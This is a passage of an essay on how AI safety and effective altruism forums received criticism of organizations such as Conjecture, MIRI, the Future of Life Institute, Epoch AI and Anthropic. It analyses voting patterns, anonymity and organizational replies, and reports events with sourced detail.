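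- Leahy had first supported releasing large models openly and later adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies of any AI company. His public statements documented both positions. A commenter objected that people would stop admitting they had changed their minds if others then questioned their character. Omega replied that he had gone from one extreme to the other without much new evidence or explanation.
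- Leahy had allegedly told investors that Conjecture was mainly interested in products, and told effective altruists that it was mainly interested in safety. Omega's sources for this were confidential.
- Conjecture had allegedly exaggerated its standing in the field when it talked to government officials. Omega gave no details and encouraged readers to ask around.

The charge about investors was the most serious, and readers disagreed about it. One had independently heard the same thing and had also been planning to write a critical post. Another, Marius, had heard from current and former staff that Leahy was very direct with investors about the risk of catastrophe. Nobody published the slides that Conjecture showed its investors, which might have settled the matter.

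Conjecture's leaders called the post "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They complained that it relied on private conversations from August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking foundation, and about 15 people who helped it choose grants. They believed one of Omega's members had taken part in those conversations or had received leaked material. They also suspected Omega was punishing them for a disagreement over strategy, because Conjecture had criticized effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic.

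Their reply conceded that Conjecture's research had been weak, which they had already said in public. They offered to debate anyone and suggested that Omega rewrite the post as a set of questions. Omega kept its main claims but made the tone more neutral, cut two details that might have come from the private talks and gave Leahy clearer credit for admitting his mistakes. It insisted that more than 90% of the post came from public information and its own impressions.

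Conjecture's staff had good reason to be upset, since people can't answer a charge without knowing what they are supposed to have said, or to whom. But the GPT-2 scores and the research papers were public, and calling the post a hit piece did not answer what Omega wrote about them. Hao's detractors had earlier called her article a hit piece too.

Testimony about working at Conjecture was prone to selection bias on both sides. A commenter had heard at least half a dozen accounts from people who had worked there or considered it, none of them positive. A current employee replied that all six colleagues they asked enjoyed working there. Unhappy people are more likely to complain to outsiders, while people who stay and answer a colleague's question are more likely to be content. Both reports could be accurate, but an outsider can't infer from them what share of Conjecture's staff were unhappy.

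### The same posts on two forums

In the days after the Conjecture post appeared, commenters compared how the two sites had scored Omega's work:

| Post | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood | 338 | 1, from 12 votes |
| Conjecture | 113, from 80 votes | 13, from 66 votes |

The Redwood figures are hard to compare, because Omega posted the full text on LessWrong several weeks late and few people there voted. The Conjecture figures are more useful. That post scored 13 points from 66 votes on LessWrong, which would mean about 40 upvotes and 26 downvotes if each vote counted for one point. On the EA Forum, it scored more than 80 points from 80 votes, which is possible only if some votes carried extra weight. The EA Forum's voters therefore liked the post on balance, while LessWrong's were probably divided.

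Commenters suggested that LessWrong readers took the criticism personally because Conjecture was closer in spirit to the rationalists, believing that AI would arrive soon and probably end in disaster. Someone pointed out that Conjecture was based in London and that Leahy had said he didn't feel at home among rationalists. LessWrong readers may also just have stricter standards for evidence.

On the EA Forum, criticism of Redwood scored three times as high as criticism of Conjecture. Simple loyalty would predict the opposite, since Redwood was much closer to the movement's leaders and its main funder. Tone may be part of the reason, as Omega was "cautiously optimistic" about Redwood but recommended that people avoid Conjecture. The two organizations also responded very differently. Redwood was also better known to forum readers, so a post about it would have attracted more votes regardless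 of the post's quality.

### The argument about anonymity

Someone created a new account to argue against anonymous hit pieces. They wanted Omega to immediately disclose its members' funding, employers and conflicts of interest, and pointed out that Omega had admitted it might have something to gain from the posts. They suggested that a small panel of trusted people could check anonymous critics' credentials and interests without revealing who the critics were.

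A reader pointed out that this author was also anonymous. The reader reasoned that if people were afraid to be seen criticizing even an anonymous account, then fear of speaking openly went deeper than they had thought, and Omega had been right to stay anonymous. The author saw no inconsistency, since they had offered to prove their identity if the forum set up a procedure, and had spread no gossip. They added that someone acting in bad faith who wanted deniability would behave much as Omega had.

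That last argument is weak, because an honest researcher afraid of losing work would behave in much the same way. But the author was right that anonymity made Omega's claims harder for readers to judge. A commenter on the EA Forum who thought Omega was acting in good faith explained that it could not use its members' reputations to support the claims that most needed support. If the writers, their sources and the officials in a story are all anonymous, readers have almost no basis for judging it. Omega acknowledged this problem when it accepted that people might discount a claim about Conjecture's investors that it couldn't document.

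Anonymity also made it hard for Omega to defend itself. When Conjecture accused the group of using leaked material, its members could have revealed their identities to show that they had never had access to the private discussion. On LessWrong, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* described them only as a technical researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the EA community.

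Several people defended the project even though they disliked its results. In *Omega's Shortform*, a commenter whom Omega thanked as Oli strongly disagreed with both posts and thought something was off about how they were written. He still wanted more of them, especially after FTX, and offered to help. He thought the most important part of the Conjecture post was its discussion of Leahy's character, which was also the part Conjecture resented most.

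Tolerating some mistakes by critics is defensible, because a critic who expects punishment for any error will publish only what is already certain, and by then it may be too late to matter. But the target usually bears the harm of a false accusation, so people who want to tolerate mistakes also need to make corrections quick and visible. Omega did this fairly well, dating its changes and marking where its recommendations had shifted.

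Marius, who had heard that Leahy was frank with investors, at first wrote that a public recommendation not to work somewhere needed an extremely high standard of evidence. Another participant, Rohin, asked whether he would demand as much evidence from someone who recommended Conjecture. Rohin argued that organizations always advertise themselves and will correct unfair criticism, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to publish a warning or correct unfair praise. He concluded that warnings should need less proof if readers are to hear both sides. Marius, who had called the recommendation unjustified, came to think only that Omega should have worded it differently. He had begun by defending an allied organization and changed his mind within the thread, which nobody did in the 2020 discussion of Hao's article.

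### Jessica Taylor and the vote on her post

In October 2021, Jessica Taylor published a long account on LessWrong, under her own name, of her time at MIRI, where she worked as a researcher from 2015 to 2017. A former member of Leverage Research, a secretive organization with some ties to the community, had just described psychological harm there, and Taylor argued that parts of that account resembled her own experience. She described a workplace where colleagues thought AI might soon kill everyone and kept their research secret even from each other. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating how soon advanced AI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that discussing it might bring AI closer. She linked this atmosphere to her own mental health crisis in 2017 and to the difficulties of others.

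Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out important context. He wrote that she had belonged to a circle around a former president of the institute, and he thought this circle's influence explained more of what had happened than MIRI did. The former president disputed this, and Alexander later added a note about their disagreement.

Taylor reported that her post's score fell from above +200 to +61, while Alexander's comment reached +382. A small number of users could cause a fall of that size. A strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma is worth 9 points, so 16 such users could remove 144 points by strongly downvoting the post, as could eight who changed their strong upvotes to strong downvotes.

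The fall could reflect new information. Alexander had added facts that most readers didn't know, and someone who had thought MIRI was the main cause of Taylor's troubles would have had good reason to become less sure. The fall could also reflect deference to Alexander, who was probably the most widely trusted writer in the community. The two explanations are hard to separate because most readers couldn't check what he said, so the weight they gave it depended on how reliable they thought he was.

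Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that Taylor's post gives a fair picture. Suppose also that a careful writer who knows the people involved has a 20% chance of saying the post leaves out something crucial if the picture is fair, and a 60% chance if it isn't. If such a writer says so, the reader should lower the estimate to 33%. For a stranger, the chances might be 40% and 60%, and the same statement should lower the estimate only to 50%. It is therefore reasonable to give Alexander's word more weight than a stranger's.

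Readers make a mistake when they count Alexander's opinion more than once. Someone who has already taken his comment into account, and then becomes more confident on seeing its score of +382, is treating those points as independent evidence, even though most of the voters knew only what Alexander had told them.

The drop in the post's own score is also harder to justify than the comment's high score. Readers could have thought Taylor's post was incomplete but still worth reading, and kept their upvotes. But in 2021 they had only one score for both opinions.

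The context Alexander added mainly concerned what had caused the harm. It didn't address Taylor's description of secrecy at MIRI, which was easy to confirm because the institute had announced in 2018 that it would keep new research private by default. People could have rejected her explanation of her illness and still asked whether so much secrecy was good for the staff. Some commenters did discuss MIRI's practices, but anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that Alexander had refuted her.

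Taylor's post passed +200, so the community does not simply protect its own from criticism. Readers gave Taylor, a former insider, a generous hearing at first, but many seem to have withdrawn it when someone they trusted more disagreed with her. Hao did not get a generous hearing even at first.

### What Cremer and Kemp said it cost them

Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge worked at institutes that study existential risk, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. In December 2021, they released *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticized the ideas on which much of that field rests. They argued that the field had built into its definition of risk the values of a small group of people who hoped for a vast, technologically advanced future. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from any particular vision of utopia, and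 to give the public more say.

Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that before she and Kemp published their paper, they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She said some colleagues had questioned their motives, and some had tried to stop them from publishing, mostly for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that anyone who criticized central figures in EA might lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified.

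That admission makes their account more credible but also limits what it can prove. Nobody has shown that a funder punished them or threatened to. They say the pressure came from other academics, who were guessing at what funders would do. Such guesses can discourage criticism in a field even if its funders would have welcomed it, because researchers don't want to risk finding out.

Many forum readers voted the post up and thanked Cremer and Kemp for publishing. Others thought the paper was poorly argued, which would explain some of the harsh reviews without money being a factor. Cremer and Kemp had noticed that reviewers who identified strongly with EA disliked the paper most. This could reflect in-group defensiveness, but honest disagreement would produce much the same pattern, because those reviewers were also more likely to hold the views the paper criticized and to know the best replies.

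Cremer and Kemp did not name the people who had allegedly tried to block the paper. This protected colleagues who may have meant well, but it also left readers unable to tell whether those people had tried to suppress the paper or had just advised, as a reviewer might, that it wasn't ready.

In June 2022, members of the EA movement announced a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of EA. The contest is good evidence that some leaders wanted to hear objections, although a prize doesn't help much if critics expect to lose their careers over what they write. Cremer and Kemp had warned that it was dangerous for a whole field to depend on a few rich people, though they had not predicted the fraud at FTX, which came to light in November 2022.

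### Names, tone and proof

| | Omega | Taylor | Cremer and Kemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Constructive about Redwood, severe about Conjecture | Personal and troubled | Academic in the paper, hurt in the forum post |
| Named? | No | Yes | Yes, but not the people they accused |
| What readers could check | Funding, papers, test scores | MIRI's secrecy policy | The paper's arguments |
| What depended on trust | Treatment of staff, talks with investors | Daily life at MIRI and its effects | Pressure not to publish |
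| Known cost to the critic | None, as nobody identified them | Public discussion of her health and friendships | Lost friends and mentors, by their account |

Omega's wish to stay anonymous looks sensible given Taylor's case in the last row. Taylor gave her name, and much of the argument about MIRI became an argument about her. That was partly unavoidable, because her own experience was her evidence. Omega avoided this by relying on funding totals and published papers, which are the same whoever cites them, but its charges that rested on its sources' word were the least successful.

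Polite criticism was not consistently received better than harsh criticism. Omega's criticism of Redwood was milder than its criticism of Conjecture and scored higher on the EA Forum, but Taylor lost most of her points even though her wording did not change. The target's reply may matter as much as the critic's tone. Thomas agreed with the central complaint about Redwood, so readers had little reason to take sides, and they spent much of a 91-comment thread discussing grants, research methods and management. By contrast, half the comments in the earlier thread on Hao's article were about journalists.

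Hao's being an outsider explains only part of the difference. Omega wrote for the forum's readers, sent a draft to Redwood and stayed to answer questions, while Hao published in a magazine and took no part in the thread. The forum was also busier in 2023, and many of its users had just learned from FTX how risky it was to trust an ally too much.

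## How organizations replied: the Singularity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Epoch AI

The Singularity Institute (later MIRI), the Future of Life Institute and Epoch AI, like Redwood and Conjecture, each had to answer a serious accusation in front of the AI safety community. Enough records survive to trace their answers from the first version to the last.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

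People repeatedly asked GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder, had published his early opinion on its blog (GiveWell, 2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and regretted that so many people laughed the subject off, but he didn't think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

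In May 2012, Karnofsky explained why in a very long post on LessWrong, which belonged to the institute he was criticizing. He published it nowhere else because he believed everyone who would care would see it there. It became the site's most upvoted post up to then.

The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI a "Friendly" utility function, meaning a formula for ranking outcomes that would lead the AI to do what humans want. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had succeeded and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its argument that the AI was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on, because the argument could contain a mistake or the AI could have a flawed picture of the world, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

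Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. He distinguished an "agent", which calculates which action would best serve its goal and takes it, from a "tool", which does the same calculation but only shows a person the result. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and deceiving the driver would serve no purpose. Nearly all software works like this, so Karnofsky expected that advanced AI could too. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing about the possibility.

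His last objection was that the theory depended on a sudden leap to superhuman AI. He thought it more likely that specialized AI would first change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless.

He then turned to the organization itself:

- It had few impressive endorsements. Supporters cited Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but both seemed to him to disagree with its views.
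- It avoided setting goals that it could visibly fail to meet.
- Its staff and supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational, but had no achievements to prove it.
- Much of its time went to blog posts and rationality training, which had little obvious connection to AI.
- In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

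Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating. He used only public information, so readers could check what he wrote. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute's leaders had approved, and said he would probably help it raise money if they persuaded him.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and supplied a comment for the top of the post. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not clearly answered in anything the institute had published. This was a specific and damaging concession about management. Muehlhauser conceded much less about AI, since he could still believe that all of Karnofsky's arguments were wrong. But he accepted that the institute had failed to make its case, and Karnofsky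 counted that in the institute's favor.

In the comments, Muehlhauser described recent reforms, including a donor database and a strategic plan. Three or four people now checked the bank accounts regularly. When he phoned the institute's advisers after taking over, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

Yudkowsky added that the improvements couldn't have happened without more money than the institute used to have. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, pointing out that many had cost very little. One reader asked whether Muehlhauser was really allowed to say such things on the internet, and another said they had just fallen in love with the institute. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run an organization, and that donations had kept the institute going until it found somebody who could.

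This candor drew criticism. One reader thought Muehlhauser sounded as if the institute was proud of no longer being completely incompetent. Another wondered whether people who had ignored basic books on management were also ignoring the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. A habit of not asking experts would matter in both management and AI theory, though bad bookkeeping alone is poor evidence about the institute's AI theory.

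### The argument over tool AI

The institute disputed the point about tools. Yudkowsky argued that calling a system a tool doesn't make its mathematics easier to get right. A planning system would still need a model of the world and some way to recognize what its user wanted, and an error in either could be disastrous. He allowed that tools might be somewhat safer.

Readers raised more concrete objections. One was that an AI that only gives directions is harmless if a driver can check them, but people would want superhuman AI for plans too complicated to check, and someone who follows a plan without understanding it has more or less let the AI act. A system administrator said the natural progression in his work was to write a program that answered a question and then, once its answers were reliable, to let it act with as little human input as possible.

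Karnofsky had anticipated part of this, the worry about reckless developers. He argued that anyone who rushed to release an agent probably wouldn't slow down for a theory of Friendliness either. That is a good answer to people who thought the theory would protect the world from careless programmers, but it doesn't address the possibility that careful people would also turn tools into agents because agents are more useful.

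Both sides were partly right. The first widely used chatbots mainly answered questions, as Karnofsky expected, and were not built around an explicit formula for human values. The same companies then gave their models the ability to act, for much the reason the system administrator gave. Karnofsky had also noticed that programmers often judge a system's intelligence by how helpful it is to people, so "Friendliness" might end up built into successful AI. That idea describes how companies later trained chatbots better than anything in the institute's theory, although the training hasn't made the models reliably safe.

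Over the next few months, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky wrote long formal replies. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute's arguments were often vague and quoted a reader who had tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's side of a debate and found large gaps. He also accepted that if a more effective and equally flexible group appeared, the institute should probably close and direct its donors to that group.

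Karnofsky thanked them but kept his recommendation. Muehlhauser had defended the institute as a group that would do whatever reduced the risk from AI. Karnofsky answered that donors can't easily hold a group with such a broad mission to account, so its people need to be more impressive. A reader then asked him to describe an organization that would meet his standard, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors held back their money. This was a fair challenge, because if donors reject a flawed group, a better one may not appear.

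### What became of the critic

The institute changed in ways that fitted the criticism. It passed its rationality training to a separate nonprofit, sold its annual conference, and in 2013 took the name MIRI and concentrated on mathematical research. Some of these changes were already under way when Karnofsky wrote, so his criticism can't explain all of them.

Karnofsky also revised his views in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He wrote that he used to assume AI experts had good reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. After getting to know the field, he concluded that no academic discipline had really studied the problem. He credited the effective altruism community with noticing it early, and now considered that community the closest thing his organization had to a peer group. He also put less weight than before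 on testing ideas through feedback, the lack of which had been one of his main complaints in 2012.

By then Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which by January 2023 was MIRI's largest financial supporter, according to Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell in 2015 and later worked for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, and a year later he defended a disputed change to its safety policy.

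Karnofsky wrote that getting to know people in the community had reduced his skepticism, but this was not his only reason for changing his mind. His other reasons included the reception of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. Even in his critique, he had called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause. He also admitted that he might have been wrong to change his mind.

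The friendly reception he got in 2012 is weaker evidence of open-mindedness than it seems. He was polite, well informed and sympathetic to the cause, and he could send donors to the institute or away from it, so the institute had an obvious reason to be gracious. The ordinary readers who upvoted him didn't have that reason, and many had spent years paying attention to the institute's ideas, so their votes are stronger evidence.

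### A grant offer in Sweden

On January 13, 2023, the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had offered $100,000 to a foundation run by the senior editors of Nya Dagbladet, a small online newspaper. One of the editors had written an editorial disputing the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and another had urged readers to vote for a Nazi group. Expo had a copy of the offer, signed by FLI's president, Max Tegmark. The offer was a public record because the foundation had filed it with Swedish officials. Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, often wrote for the newspaper.

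Expo had first contacted FLI a month before. Tegmark replied by email: "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." When Expo sent him the letter, he stopped answering. On December 18 another board member, Anthony Aguirre, confirmed that FLI had paid nothing and did not plan to, and suggested that Tegmark had stopped replying for personal reasons. Two days before Christmas, a law firm wrote that FLI had decided against the grant before Expo got in touch, but no one explained the letter.

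FLI later said it had turned the foundation down in November, so Tegmark's denial may have been literally true in December. It was still misleading, because he had written to the foundation in September that FLI had "approved a grant", and anyone who read the denial would assume he had written no such thing.

The story reached the EA Forum within hours, in a thread titled *[Linkpost] FLI alleged to have offered funding to far right foundation* (2023). Bensinger later compiled a timeline in another thread, *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*. These are its main entries, in Pacific time:

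| Time | Hours after the article | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 12:46 a.m. | 0 | Expo publishes |
| 4:20 a.m. | 3½ | Someone mentions the story on the EA Forum |
| 6:46 a.m. | 6 | Shakeel Hashim asks why FLI hasn't fully explained itself |
| 9:18 p.m. | 20½ | Hashim writes that FLI's failure to condemn the newspaper is very weird |
| January 14, 3:43 a.m. | 27 | A user called titotal writes that if the letter is genuine, someone at FLI is "grossly incompetent or malicious" |
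| 8:16 a.m. | 31½ | A user called Jason writes that FLI's "stonewalling" points to a sinister explanation |
| 6:39 p.m. | 42 | Tegmark posts FLI's first public statement |

Hashim was head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, but said he was speaking for himself. He called the report "absolutely horrifying" if true, and wrote that people who knowingly funded neo-Nazis should have no place in the community. By January 15 his comment had 110 points of karma and 109 for agreement.

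Some people in the thread looked through Nya Dagbladet's front page and found it closer to an ordinary right-wing populist site than to a neo-Nazi one. Others replied with links to its articles on the Holocaust. A Swede who knew Expo's work put the chance that the letter was a forgery below 5%.

Commenters also guessed at motives. One thought it more likely than not that Tegmark had withdrawn the offer only because Expo found out. Another wondered whether FLI had never meant to pay and had written the letter to help the foundation get registered. There was reason to doubt that the letter helped, since Expo had reported that the officials told the foundation they couldn't take into account money it hadn't yet received.

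A user called Jim made the best guess, which was that FLI had approved the grant subject to further checks and then withdrawn it. FLI later gave roughly the same explanation. At one point his comment had 25 points of karma and −31 for agreement, so readers thought it worth reading but wrong. People later called the comment entirely correct, which was too generous, because Jim had also bet that the story contained a major misrepresentation. FLI had in fact offered the money, and Expo had reported that FLI never paid it.

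### Three statements in five days

FLI's first public statement was defensive. FLI accused Expo of using a "clickbait" headline and disputed the description of the foundation as pro-Nazi. As evidence, it pointed out that the Swedish government had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000, while FLI had given it nothing. FLI condemned racism but not the newspaper, and declined to apologize for engaging with people across the political spectrum.

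Readers of the thread quickly pointed out that Swedish press subsidies are politically neutral by design, so a subsidy is not an endorsement of a newspaper's views. Several people asked why FLI had approved a grant before finding out who was applying. One reader said he respected Tegmark for not giving in to "the inquisition", then withdrew the comment after another participant pressed him on it.

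On January 16, FLI added a paragraph to its statement, calling Nazi groups despicable and saying it regretted not understanding the foundation sooner. Someone who had speculated that Tegmark might be drifting to the far right found this reassuring and now thought FLI had made an honest mistake. He wanted people to stop dissecting public statements. Another reader replied that dissecting the first statement had led to a better one. The timing supports this, since FLI added the paragraph after readers criticized the original.

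The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) gave the full explanation two days later. FLI wrote that it evaluates a proposal, tells the applicant whether it intends to fund it, and then investigates further before offering a contract. The Swedish proposal had passed the early stages but failed the later investigation in November. FLI admitted that its initial vetting had been inadequate. It denied that Shapiro would have earned anything from the grant, and promised to look into the history of unfamiliar organizations before taking a proposal that far again.

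It also explained the delay. Tegmark's mother had died on December 15, the day Expo made contact. FLI's treasurer was on maternity leave, and its secretary had been abroad for two weeks.

FLI's earlier statement looked worse after the new one, in which it said it had rejected the foundation after finding that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine of keeping ethnic groups apart. If so, FLI had known this for two months when it cited Swedish government funding to cast doubt on Expo's description. FLI also published no proof that it had sent the rejection in November. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism found it odd that a funder would announce a sum of money before seriously checking the recipient, and still suspected that something had gone very wrong.

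### Who owed whom an apology

The second thread was mostly about how forum users had behaved. Bensinger called it absurd to demand a public explanation from FLI two hours after the discussion began, and thought several people should apologize. Someone else pointed out that the Centre for Effective Altruism had taken about four days to publish a statement after FTX collapsed.

Hashim apologized, writing that he had been too hasty and should have had more sympathy for FLI's position. He had been upset because a few days earlier Bostrom had apologized badly for an old racist email, and Hashim wanted other non-white members to know the movement wasn't racist. Jason apologized for being unclear and explained that by "stonewalling" he had meant FLI's month of poor answers to Expo.

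A month of silence is much stronger evidence than six hours of it. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that FLI knowingly backed extremists. An innocent organization might have a 10% chance of explaining itself fully within six hours of an article, and a guilty one a 5% chance. Six hours of silence should raise the reader's estimate only to 31%. Over a month of questions from a reporter, an innocent organization might have an 80% chance of explaining itself, and a guilty one a 20% chance. A month of silence should therefore raise the estimate to 63%. So Jason's argument was reasonable for December, but would have been very weak for the morning of January 13. Even the argument about December became much weaker once people learned of Tegmark's bereavement.

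Some critics conceded only part of the case. Titotal accepted that people had been too quick to assume malice, but maintained that the first statement was very bad and that people had been right to criticize it. Readers downvoted one of titotal's comments so heavily that someone asked them to stop, because a score below zero would also hide Bensinger's timeline beneath it. Bensinger overstated what Hashim had written in a follow-up comment, and corrected this after another participant objected.

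Forum users first believed the worst about FLI, then scolded those who had. Both reactions were partly fair. No one has shown that FLI knowingly funded neo-Nazis, but it had promised $100,000 to people whose published views it could have found with a short search.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished math problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. Epoch told them to keep the problems confidential and avoid discussing them by email, so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

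In January 2025, a contractor revealed on LessWrong that this support included funding and that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known about it. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not systematically, and it had never named the lab. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had never seen a separate "holdout" set, which Epoch could use to check OpenAI's results.

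Readers were not very reassured. One told Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed doubted that a written promise would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had been kept. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, because researchers can run it on many small experimental models to see which changes work and build better models faster. Some contributors might have refused to help with that, particularly those who thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI.

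A reader soon noticed that Besiroglu's reassurance about the holdout set conflicted with a Reddit comment by Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician. Glazer had written that Epoch was still developing the set, which meant it did not yet exist. He believed that OpenAI's score was genuine, but Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the set was ready.

The full facts appeared in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

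- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 holdout problems that Epoch was finalizing.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced the benchmark in November, and got it shortly before OpenAI announced o3.
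- The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

The last item weakens Besiroglu's first explanation. He had blamed the contract for much of the secrecy, but Epoch could have told every mathematician that an AI company was involved, and many would have wanted to know. A reader suspected that Epoch kept quiet because people might refuse to take part. The contractor who started the dispute was more charitable, suggesting that the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have been the ones who dealt with OpenAI.

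The holdout set is useful but can detect only fairly large score inflation. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Even if it was never trained on those solutions, it could score 13 points higher or lower by chance on 50 equally hard holdout problems. If training on the solutions had raised its score by 10 points, comparing the two scores would often fail to show it.

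An OpenAI researcher then said that the company had not used FrontierMath at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. The contractor accepted that, if this was true, it had been wrong to repeat a rumor in the original post that OpenAI used the problems for validation. The contractor also corrected a mistake about when Epoch had updated its paper, but the main charge did not depend on either point.

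Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also contacted existing contributors. When someone asked about its next benchmark, an Epoch employee guessed that Epoch would keep it entirely private "to the extent this is feasible for us", but declined to commit to that. When another reader asked whether keeping FrontierMath private had been feasible in the same sense, the employee wasn't sure.

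### Why readers were harsh

In all three disputes, people in the community readily believed serious criticism of an allied organization, which a simple theory of group loyalty would not predict. They may have believed it because the facts were clear, because their ties to the organization were weak, or because the critic wrote on the community's own forums.

| | What readers could be sure of | Ties to the community | Where the criticism appeared |
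|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Its director had admitted poor management | Very close | LessWrong |
| Future of Life Institute | Tegmark had signed the letter, for unknown reasons | Looser, mostly through people | A Swedish magazine |
| Epoch AI | Epoch had admitted concealing the funding | Fairly close, through staff and funders | LessWrong |

Weak ties to the organizations are the least convincing explanation for how the community responded. The Singularity Institute was closer to LessWrong's readers than any other organization, yet they gave its critic a record number of votes. Epoch had taken money from Open Philanthropy, but only a few people in the thread appealed to friendship. One had known Jaime Sevilla, its director, for about ten years and was confident that he meant well. Someone replied that good intentions only affect how long people take to give in to bad incentives.

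The community's ties to each organization may have affected the tone, however. Nobody suggested that the Singularity Institute's staff should leave the community, whereas Hashim raised that possibility for anyone at FLI who had knowingly funded neo-Nazis. This difference proves little, because supporting neo-Nazis would be far worse than bad bookkeeping. In the thread about FLI, several people argued that it had never been central to effective altruism. Others disagreed, because FLI had received money from Open Philanthropy and had run a booth at an EA conference. People find it easier to condemn an organization they don't consider their own, but they may also disown an organization because they need to condemn it.

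Karnofsky and the contractor benefited from posting on a forum the community used, where they could answer questions and correct their mistakes in front of readers. That advantage can't explain why EA Forum users believed Expo, an outside critic writing for a general audience. A few users thought Expo had exaggerated, but hardly anyone treated its hostility to the far right as a reason to ignore the letter.

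The clarity of the facts best explains these responses, with one large exception. Readers could see Tegmark's signature and read Epoch's admission, so denying the basic charge would have been foolish. But the harshest comments about FLI concerned its motive, the least clear part of the story, and people wrote many of them before FLI had commented publicly. The mood at the time probably explains these comments better. FTX had collapsed two months earlier and Bostrom's apology was only days old, so members had reason to feel ashamed of having trusted allies and to want outsiders to see them condemn racism. Psychologists would call this the black sheep effect, in which people judge wayward members of their own group more harshly than outsiders.

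Something similar may have happened to Epoch. By January 2025 many readers distrusted OpenAI because of its exit agreements and its treatment of safety staff, and some of the anger at Epoch was about OpenAI. One EA Forum user asked how much more OpenAI would extract from effective altruism. Readers might have responded more mildly if Epoch had kept the same secrecy for a popular funder, but there is no comparable case to test this.

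The replies also clarified the facts. Muehlhauser and Besiroglu each confirmed the main complaint, so readers could move on to discussing how serious it was and what should change. FLI didn't do this properly until January 18, and its earlier answers gave readers new things to criticize. When EA Forum users discussed Hao's article in 2020, nobody from OpenAI confirmed or denied anything, and Hao hadn't published the internal documents she relied on, so her reporting was much easier to doubt than Expo's.

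## Anthropic and the dispute over its commitments

Many members of the AI safety community still regard Anthropic as the most responsible of the leading AI companies, and many have friends there, own its shares or hope for its funding. Even its critics on the forums seldom claim that its rivals are better. They complain that Anthropic won the community's trust by making promises, or letting people believe it had made them, and then did not keep them.

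### The promise about the frontier

Several people say that Anthropic committed in its early years to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, which would have meant letting other companies release the most powerful models first. This answered the obvious objection from people worried about a race, that starting another AI company would make it worse.

In April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of the testimony in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Ruben Bloom, the LessWrong moderator who posts as Ruby, recalled that in 2022 Anthropic employees explained their willingness to work for a company in the race by saying that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". Mowshowitz had the same impression. Gwern has described talking to Dario Amodei in October 2022 and coming away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only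 its second-best ones. Moskovitz, an early investor, has said he understood the policy much the same way.

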